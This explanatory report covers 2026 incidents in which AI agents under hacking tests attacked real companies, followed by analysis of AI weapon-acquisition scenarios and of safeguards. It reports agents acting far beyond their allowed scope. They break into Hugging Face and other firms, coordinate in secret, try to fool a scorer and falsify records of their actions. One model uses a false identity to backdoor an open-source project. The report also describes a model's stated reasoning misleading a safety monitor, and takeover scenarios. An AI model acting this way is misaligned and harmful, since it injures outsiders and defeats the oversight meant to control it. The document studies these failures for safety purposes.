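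Researchers can sometimes check what a model writes against its internal activity. While one Claude model was removing the traces of a cheat, Anthropic found activity in patterns it associates with strategic manipulation and avoiding detection. This is evidence that the concealment was not accidental. It doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a lasting goal or only a better score on that task, a difference that matters for predicting what the model would do next.

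## Intrusions into real companies by AI models under test in 2026

When Anthropic published its simulated blackmail experiments in 2025, it knew of no real case of a model behaving that way. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. By the end of September, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Meta and Google had all reported or confirmed incidents in which a model under test affected outsiders.

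The best-documented cases, from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, all happened during tests of hacking ability. The testers had asked the models to attack a practice target, but the models went on to attack or deceive people who had no part in the test.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to obtain a "flag", hidden data that proves the attack worked. The agents were told that they could use only that vulnerability and that any other method would fail. OpenAI ran the tasks in a sandbox that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do.

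Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. Agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked.

OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but they all used an internal service that supplied them with software, and some found that they could leave notes for one another there. OpenAI's agents had first done this in May, two months before the attack.

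| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another and later reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the shared service | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to the benchmark, but staff on call advised that the run need not stop |
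| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and let testing resume |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' credentials that were publicly exposed | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Still had runs active at OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
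| 19–21 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion on 20 July, and it told the public the next day |

OpenAI staff therefore saw parts of the problem three times before the attack. After the July outage they fixed the flaws they knew about, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet realize how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

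The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access to several groups of machines. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

In its spring survey of four companies, METR judged that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not keep a large one hidden from an active investigation. The July agents differed from a rogue deployment in that OpenAI had started every run itself, but for eleven days OpenAI did not know what many of them were doing.

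### What the agents wanted

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

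OpenAI and the METR investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by a forbidden method.

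Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the hour with the most new participants. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The motives overlapped heavily, with 97 agents showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, so the split is approximate.

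On both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but the difference between the accounts affects how far such an attack might spread. An agent looking for an answer key can stop when it finds the file, but one trying to learn how an unseen scorer works has a reason to search almost anywhere. Some agents broke into more of Hugging Face's systems to look for the scorer or the programs they were supposed to attack.

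OpenAI had not set up the transcript-reading scorer that the agents were worried about, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hacked account because it would be social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

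The agents also helped one another. One agent that was running low on its computing budget passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the group. OpenAI had given each agent a single task, but together they built a large project that no human had assigned.

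It is unclear whether this was a new goal. The project still aimed for passing scores on the benchmark, and OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. The agents may have cooperated out of trained habit in a setting where cooperation did harm. As in Vaid's experiments on cheating, most agents followed their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it.

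Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts they successfully tested a way to do so on a small scale. Nearly all their reasoning about falsification concerned the automated scorer rather than human investigators. But Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also redact their report, although the investigators state that they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions.

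OpenAI's own review covered how training had produced the behaviour, which the investigation did not. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, drove most of the attack. Training had sometimes rewarded it for copying hidden answers or for breaking into parts of its environment that it was not supposed to use, and both behaviours became more common as training went on.

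### Anthropic's first explanation

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes them. All three occurred in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

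In one test, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on the practice target, so it discovered the real company's website and attacked it. It did this in four runs, obtaining passwords and reaching a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. It needed an email address to open an account and spent much of the run looking for one, at one point trying to get money for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get into its database.

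In the third incident, an internal research model lost contact with its practice target and scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into a real company's application, later recognised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic concluded in July that these incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It reasoned that the models had been told something false and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

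### Anthropic's change of view

By 9 September, Anthropic had abandoned that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm.

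The clearest evidence concerned Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information from the original run separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the original run, the model had reached that conclusion about 1% of the time.

Anthropic then edited what the model had seen and restarted it from recorded points in the run. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, compared with about 11% without the signs. But it went ahead with publishing in roughly 45% of replays either way. Since changing the model's stated belief hardly changed its actions, a mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation.

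An unambiguous message that the site was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise also did so in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in 40% when the model had taken three more steps after the reminder.

The replays also weakened the encouraging part of the July account, that the internal research model had stopped its own attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision may have been luck. But when the instructions offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always took it soon after losing its target.

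Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise. Proof that the company was long established made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

The evidence for recklessness is stronger than the evidence that Mythos 5 misrepresented its beliefs. For the claim of misrepresentation, Anthropic relied partly on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output sometimes suggested that the model registered the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. But these tools can also produce unfounded explanations, and Anthropic called the results inconclusive.

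A wider search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and found no others of similar severity. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It eventually broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. The software fault was a major cause of the intrusion, because the model would have stopped at its first attempt to give up if the command had worked.

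In all four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened. It considered the behaviour a more severe form of problems it had already seen.

METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and METR does not appear to have published a report from it as of early December 2026. In October, METR published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review is not a substitute for an inquiry into the incidents, because it was based only on Anthropic's August Risk Report and Anthropic could veto its publication.

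### Testing newer models in simulations

Four incidents are too few to estimate how often models behave this way. Anthropic therefore built simulated hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

Mythos 5 was the outlier, doing at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Rates did not follow a simple trend with model age, because Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest, 12%, and several models older than Mythos 5 were between 21% and 39%.

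These percentages come from runs in which an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often customers create similar conditions, so the percentages do not estimate what the models would do in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. This was true, so the experiment cannot fully separate biased reasoning from a correct guess.

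None of Anthropic's production models, including Mythos 5, carried out a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. Along with OpenAI's findings about its own training, this suggests that rewarding a model for small cheats can make a serious intrusion more likely.

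### The UK, Meta and Google incidents

In its test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, again without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

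In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model spent 34 hours trying to insert a backdoor. When someone challenged it, it used a false identity to vouch for itself and rewrote the project's record of changes. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. This case involved concealment, but Anthropic's statement that Claude had not concealed anything covered only the four incidents in its own tests.

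AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they were better at recognising a test.

The AISI figures also show that incident rates depend heavily on whether a model has the opportunity to reach outsiders. Anthropic found serious intrusions in seven of 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, whereas AISI saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. In most of Anthropic's transcripts, the model had no chance to reach an outsider, while AISI gave the model internet access and a hacking task.

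Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Four developers were affected, so a mistake by one contractor or a flaw in one company's training cannot explain all the incidents.

### Who set the goal, who chose the act and who intended the harm

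In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an attack in which AI did a similar share of the work for human attackers. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers divided the attacks into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences.

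| Case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the harmful act? | Did a human intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The hackers | The hackers chose the targets, and Claude chose many of the steps | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI set the tasks, and the agents set up the joint project | The agents | No |
| Malicious package by Mythos 5 | Anthropic | The model | No |
| Attack by Opus 4.7 on a company with a similar name | Anthropic | The model, which assumed the company was part of the exercise | No |
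| Deception of an open-source project | AISI | The model | No |

The espionage campaign was misuse because people wanted the harm and chose the victims, even though they did little of the work. Without Claude, the group could still have tried to spy on the same organisations, though presumably more slowly. The attack on Hugging Face had no such human attacker behind it. The share of the work an AI does is therefore a poor guide to whether a harm is AI-initiated.

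The hardest question in the 2026 cases is who chose the act, since people had told every one of these models to hack something. Opus 4.7 came closest to making an honest mistake about the target, but it was at fault for hardly considering whether it had permission. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then published it. The attack by the agents at OpenAI is the clearest of these cases of AI-initiated harm, because the agents had explicit instructions about which method to use and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope.

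### Was the AI or its developer the actor?

OpenAI concluded from its incident that defenders should no longer assume that sophisticated cyberattacks "require continuous human direction" or are limited by the attention of individual attackers. Agents can pursue many routes at once and build on one another's discoveries. OpenAI expects criminals and other hostile groups to start using such collectives of agents soon, so its lesson is partly about human attackers with better tools.

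Critics such as Hannes Cools object to calling the incidents "rogue AI". They argue that people had removed the safeguards and that the phrase shifts blame from those people to the machine.

The record gives the critics considerable support. OpenAI disabled its safeguards, gave agents impossible tasks, rewarded earlier cheating during training and let a test continue after its staff had traced a security alert to that test. Anthropic and Irregular failed to check that their machines were offline, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline. AISI chose to give its test internet access, which it no longer does as standard practice.

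The companies' later experiments also suggest that normal safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. Anthropic found that its classifiers against hacking would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely, but the classifiers reacted to the test's instructions and would have prevented the test from running at all. When Anthropic left the instructions out, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the models' actions.

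Other safeguards were less reliable. One of Anthropic's internal monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when given that reasoning and about 50% without it. The incidents are therefore not evidence that models attack outsiders despite ordinary protections, but they also do not establish that those protections would always work.

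Removing a safeguard gives a model the opportunity to do harm, but the model's propensity also affects whether it does. All the models in Anthropic's simulated exercises ran under the same conditions, yet their rates of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82%. In AISI's test, 34 of the 43 runs involved no unsanctioned action.

The developers can still be responsible, because they trained the models. OpenAI, for example, can be responsible for the attack on Hugging Face even though its agents chose the target. The evidence points to models that pursued a test result much too far, with the partial exception of the joint project at OpenAI. The word "rogue" is misleading here, mainly because it suggests an AI that has turned against its makers for its own purposes.

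This criticism narrows OpenAI's point about human direction but does not refute it. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, divided up the work or steered the attack during its three days, but people had started every run and paid for the computing power. The attack quickly weakened when many of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended together early on 12 July. The incident is good evidence that agents can conduct an intrusion without human guidance, but much weaker evidence that they could keep one going without resources that humans provide.

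The critics' emphasis on human decisions is also more useful for preventing a repeat. After the incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring of the agents' reasoning as they work. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

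## Whether an AI could acquire weapons on its own initiative

The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 were looking for test answers, scoring programs and passwords. None tried to obtain a weapon. The argument that a future AI might do so rests on scenarios, in which an author supposes that an AI has certain goals and abilities, then works out what it could do with them. A scenario can reveal a danger that nobody is guarding against, but it is poor evidence of how likely that danger is.

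The evidence on misuse is firmer. In September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on threats it had detected. The report includes cases of scientific researchers using the company's models in work on biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*.

### From an unintended goal to a weapon

The argument for AI-initiated acquisition has five steps:

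1. An AI comes to pursue something its developers did not intend.
2. It can pursue this better if it keeps running and gains money, computing power and influence, which are useful for almost any goal.
3. People may notice and try to shut it down or retrain it.
4. The AI would therefore benefit from some way of defeating or deterring those people, and a weapon is one such way.
5. The AI is able to get a weapon and judges the attempt worth the risk.

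The best-known careful treatment of the early steps is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. He estimated the chance of six things happening by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones had happened: that people can build advanced AI agents that plan strategically (65%), that they have strong incentives to do so (80%), that aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use (40%), that some misaligned agents seek power in harmful ways (65%), that this grows until humanity has lost power for good (40%), and that the loss is a catastrophe (95%). The product of these estimates is about 5%. If the first two were certain and the others unchanged, it would be about 10%.

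Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. In the post announcing the work, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he called his views rough and unstable. His figure covers every way AI might disempower people, so it is not an estimate of the chance that an AI acquires a weapon.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training shapes an AI's behaviour without giving developers control over its goals. They expect a superhuman AI to have goals incompatible with human survival and to be able to achieve them.

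In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and asks whether they could. He imagines them setting up a base with enough destructive power that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. In this scenario, weapons could be useful to AI systems as a deterrent even if they were never fired.

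The 2026 incidents support the first step and part of the second. To help with a task, agents took passwords and computing power that nobody had offered them. The incidents offer little support for the fourth step, because a pathogen, unlike a password, would almost never help an agent finish its work. An AI with a long-term goal would also have less conspicuous options than acquiring weapons, such as earning money or making itself hard to replace. In its spring survey, METR reported no serious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

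### Through people, laboratories or existing weapons

Scenarios differ in how the AI gets a weapon. In some, it persuades, pays, deceives or threatens people. Karnofsky argues that this would not take superhuman intelligence, because AI systems could rely on their large numbers. He estimates that a developer who had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and recruit allies, who would rent property and servers under their own names.

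Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its developer, obtains money, gets people to act on its behalf and eventually causes a pandemic. They offer it as an illustration and do not predict that events would follow this course.

Current models have some of the abilities this route needs. Claude Mythos 5, for example, tried to deceive the people behind an open-source project. But Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing when testers gave it money to invest, so it seems far from able to recruit and pay a workforce.

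Automated laboratories are a second route. Some companies let customers design experiments online, which robots then carry out. An AI that used such a service would need fewer people to do manual work, though the company's staff would still supply materials, maintain the machines and decide which jobs to accept.

The third route is to take over weapons that already exist. Karnofsky expects armed forces to use AI in drones and aircraft, which could give it direct control of them. An AI that took over such weapons would need no laboratory, materials or manual skill. The danger depends largely on how much control people give it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

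### Tests in which an agent did the work

AI agents have carried out some of the relevant steps in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes two long virology tasks in which a model works through acquiring a pathogen, including planning and writing laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on one of them, above the 0.8 that Anthropic uses as a sign that a model needs stronger safeguards. The testers had assigned the tasks, and all the work was on a computer.

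Anthropic also tested models that operate a computer for a user. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly helped in small ways with efforts to develop chemical weapons. Operating a computer is closer to taking action than answering questions is, but the models were still going along with someone else's harmful purpose.

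An agent has also directed harmless physical experiments. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots and asked it to carry out two well-known chemical reactions. The model worked out the procedure, wrote the instructions for the machines and corrected an error in its own code. People moved the sample plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

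*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider set of tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One examines whether a model copies itself to other machines when repeatedly threatened with termination. Another examines whether several agents work together to obtain money or sensitive information illegally. The biological and chemical tests are separate, and cover hazardous knowledge and the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols.

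None of these tests measured whether a model would try to acquire a weapon without being asked. Such a test would be hard to build because researchers would have to give the model a believable reason and opportunity to seek a weapon without suggesting that it should. A capable model might well recognise such an unusual situation as a test.

### Skill, helpers and dependence on industry

Making a biological weapon takes physical work and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having money and trained scientists, and an AI would also have to direct someone else's physical work from a distance. Anthropic's February report notes that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Its August report adds some evidence from industry that language models have so far had little effect on how long biotechnology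 products take to develop, mainly because of physical bottlenecks, according to a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thinks people in the field underestimate future progress but agrees that the bottlenecks are real.

This is a good reason to doubt that current models could make such a weapon by themselves. It applies most strongly to an AI working through novices, like those who struggled in the laboratory trial, and less strongly to an AI that hired experienced laboratory staff, who would already have the skill. It has little bearing on whether an AI could take over existing weapons.

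An AI that relied on human helpers would also face the risk that any of them might refuse, make a mistake or go to the police. If it needed 20 people and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none did would be about 36%. When helpers know and share the AI's purpose, the human-attacker template partly applies, because there is again a person who intends the harm and whom the police can look for. The template does not fit helpers who have been deceived, and it fits only loosely those who take the money without asking what the work is for.

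An AI would also have reasons not to destroy the people and industry it relies on. Its computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, so an AI that killed the people who provide them might soon stop running. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI as dependent on people as today's systems are deliberately kills nearly everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares account for this objection in their story, where an AI called Sable needs human workers until machines can replace them.

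The objection is weaker against an AI that wants a weapon to make threats, because a threat can leave industry intact. The objection also depends on the AI thinking ahead. Anthropic attributed its 2026 incidents partly to recklessness, and a reckless system might not consider its long-term needs.

### Between the weapons and misalignment categories

Company frameworks split this scenario between weapons thresholds, which mostly describe AI helping people, and misalignment thresholds, which mostly describe sabotage inside AI companies. Academic classifications often make a similar division. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several. One separates malicious people from AI systems with misaligned goals. Another has categories for "criminal weaponization" and "state weaponization", neither of which fits an AI that acquires a weapon for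 itself.

In the weapons chapters of Anthropic's February report, the actors are individuals, small groups and moderately resourced teams. The sabotage chapter lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code, corrupting the training of later models or influencing government decisions, but acquiring a weapon isn't among them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, likewise concerns what a model could do with its access inside an organisation.

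The closest item on the list is the fifth, in which a model copies its weights to an outside server and pays for or steals computing power to keep itself running. Anthropic says this would make the model more likely to cause harm later, but does not list the various ways it might do so. The one connection it draws to its chapters on misuse is that "bad actors" might steal the weights from the new location. Anthropic considered this danger fairly low compared with most of the other items, partly because the model might run out of money or break down.

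The two categories are closest in the part on automated research. Anthropic's current policy lists weapons development, along with energy, robotics and AI, as a field where very fast progress could be dangerous. In its February report, the company warns that models with dangerous goals could cause "unbounded harm" if they were doing much of the research in such fields, because they could use the new technology themselves. In weapons development, this would mean an AI with its own aims had access to a weapons laboratory. But Anthropic limits its tests to AI research for now, partly because that is easier to assess. It rated the whole risk very low in February because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research.

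According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also examined in August whether AI was speeding up work in other fields, including weapons development, and mostly found that it was too early to tell. Such research could give early warning of a dangerous technology, but it doesn't address whether an AI might start a weapons project.

The list of eight was the same in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, explains that Anthropic judged dangers outside the list to be low because its staff had thought carefully and could identify only these eight. The post calls this argument unsatisfying. Mowshowitz also rejects it, because a company that has prepared for eight known dangers has learned little about the ones it did not foresee. He adds that an escape by Anthropic's strongest internal model, known only as Model 2, would probably be quite bad.

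Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident about Model 2 than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in ability. The rating covers misalignment in general and has no separate figure for weapons.

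The same gap appears in other work. Liu and colleagues explain that they run biological tests because a model could help threat actors. Even when they discuss cyberattacks that an AI carries out from start to finish, they describe the benefit to a "malicious user". OpenAI's framework also leaves biological harm by a self-copying model to its biology category, which mostly covers help given to people.

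Companies already test for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, and an AI would need both to acquire weapons on its own initiative. That is a reasonable argument against giving the overlap its own category, but it was more convincing when models clearly lacked the ability. Anthropic now says that its stronger models may already be able to give significant help with known weapons. Its case that the risk is still low depends heavily on safeguards, most of which it designed to stop people.

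### Which safeguards need a human to act on

Some of these safeguards would work just as well if an AI were seeking the weapon, but others depend on a person who makes a request, holds an account or fears prison.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Effect if an AI acts unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA sequences | The order | The same for any buyer |
| Checks on DNA customers | The buyer's identity and purpose | Weak if an honest person places the order |
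| Locks and guards on dangerous materials | The material | Largely the same |
| Classifiers | Text going into and out of a model | Effective only where the developer runs them |
| Refusal training | A harmful request | Limited, since there may be no request |
| Vetting and account bans | The customer | Weak, since the customer may be innocent |
| Criminal punishment | A person's fear of it | None on the AI, some on its helpers |
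| Monitoring of agents | The AI's own actions | Designed for this case, but lost if the AI escapes |

DNA screening belongs in both groups. Companies that make DNA to order commonly compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. The sequence check works against any buyer, while the customer check assumes that a buyer's identity and record help predict what will happen to the DNA.

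Classifiers can block dangerous text whether a person or an agent prompted it, but only while they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its contractors' use of its models from May 2025 to April 2026. They also would not cover a copy of a model on someone else's server.

Companies also switch classifiers off for customers they trust. At the time of its February report, Anthropic could exempt up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic later released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of partners, with the relevant safeguards removed. Vetting customers is a sensible protection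 against malicious ones, but it does little against a model that acts on its own initiative, and the exemptions give such a model more freedom in the places where people do advanced biology.

Refusal training may still help when one agent asks another for assistance. One agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but most of the others on the message board took part. Copies of the same model are likely to share whatever disposition led one of them to start the project.

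### An unwitting contractor

Suppose an AI with a harmful aim hires a laboratory contractor by email and describes the work as ordinary research. The contractor has a good record, believes the description and does the physical work.

If the work requires a dangerous DNA sequence, sequence screening can still catch the order. The customer check probably won't, because the contractor is a real professional who answers every question honestly. The check would work better if the seller also had to find out who commissioned the work and confirm this independently.

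Refusals and account bans by the AI's developer offer little protection here, because the contractor never asks that AI for anything harmful, and the account the AI runs under may belong to a business that knows nothing about the project. Banning the account would stop those runs, but only if somebody noticed them first. The contractor might, however, ask a different company's chatbot about a confusing part of the procedure, and that company's classifiers could then flag the question.

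The threat of punishment does not deter the AI, and it does not deter a contractor who is unaware of committing a crime. Liability for carelessness might still help, because it gives laboratories a reason to ask who their clients are and what the work is for. The contractor may also become suspicious without any legal pressure, as someone on the open-source project did when they challenged Claude Mythos 5.

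The case shows that "assumes a human actor" can mean two things. Some safeguards need a person somewhere in the process, such as a contractor who can ask questions or a customer who has to explain an order to the seller. These can work against an AI as long as it depends on people for physical work. Other safeguards need a person who intends the harm, and they fail here even though a human does all the physical work. Stronger checks on the ultimate client would help whether that client is an AI or a human, since a terrorist could deceive a contractor in the same way.

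## Whether uplift can be extended to an AI as actor

The unwitting contractor example reverses the usual roles, because the AI has the harmful aim and a person supplies the skill it lacks. To apply uplift to an AI actor, an analyst must choose a different comparison. The alternative to the AI could be nothing, a human expert, the same AI without some resource, or a world in which the developer never released the model.

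Uplift is useful for studying misuse because it compares two cases, measures the difference and gives a company a threshold for acting. An extension should keep as much of this as possible. The invented AI described earlier can serve as a test. In a year, it makes 10 attacks that nobody asked for, each with a 5% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.5.

### A baseline of zero

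The most literal extension compares the risk with the AI to the risk with nothing in its place. If the absolute risk with the AI is 0.5, the uplift is 0.5 minus zero, which is the same number the analyst started with. Calling it uplift adds no information and may suggest a comparison that nobody has made.

A ratio is even less useful, since dividing by zero cannot distinguish a model with 0.5 expected successes from one with 50.

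### Comparison with a human expert

An analyst could instead compare the AI with a skilled person or team attempting the same attack. If a human expert would succeed 2.5% of the time, the hypothetical AI is twice as likely to succeed. Researchers can measure this ratio by assigning the same task to both.

But the number stays the same however often the AI attacks, so the comparison measures capability and leaves out propensity.

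Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used human staff as a reference point for sabotage. It considered serious harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with as little oversight as senior employees have. The comparison with employees covered only part of the estimate, because the likelihood would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals, even occasionally, and on how closely people monitored them.

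Comparisons with people can still indicate when a company should look more closely. CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can trace to their cause. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% would be able to replace its research staff.

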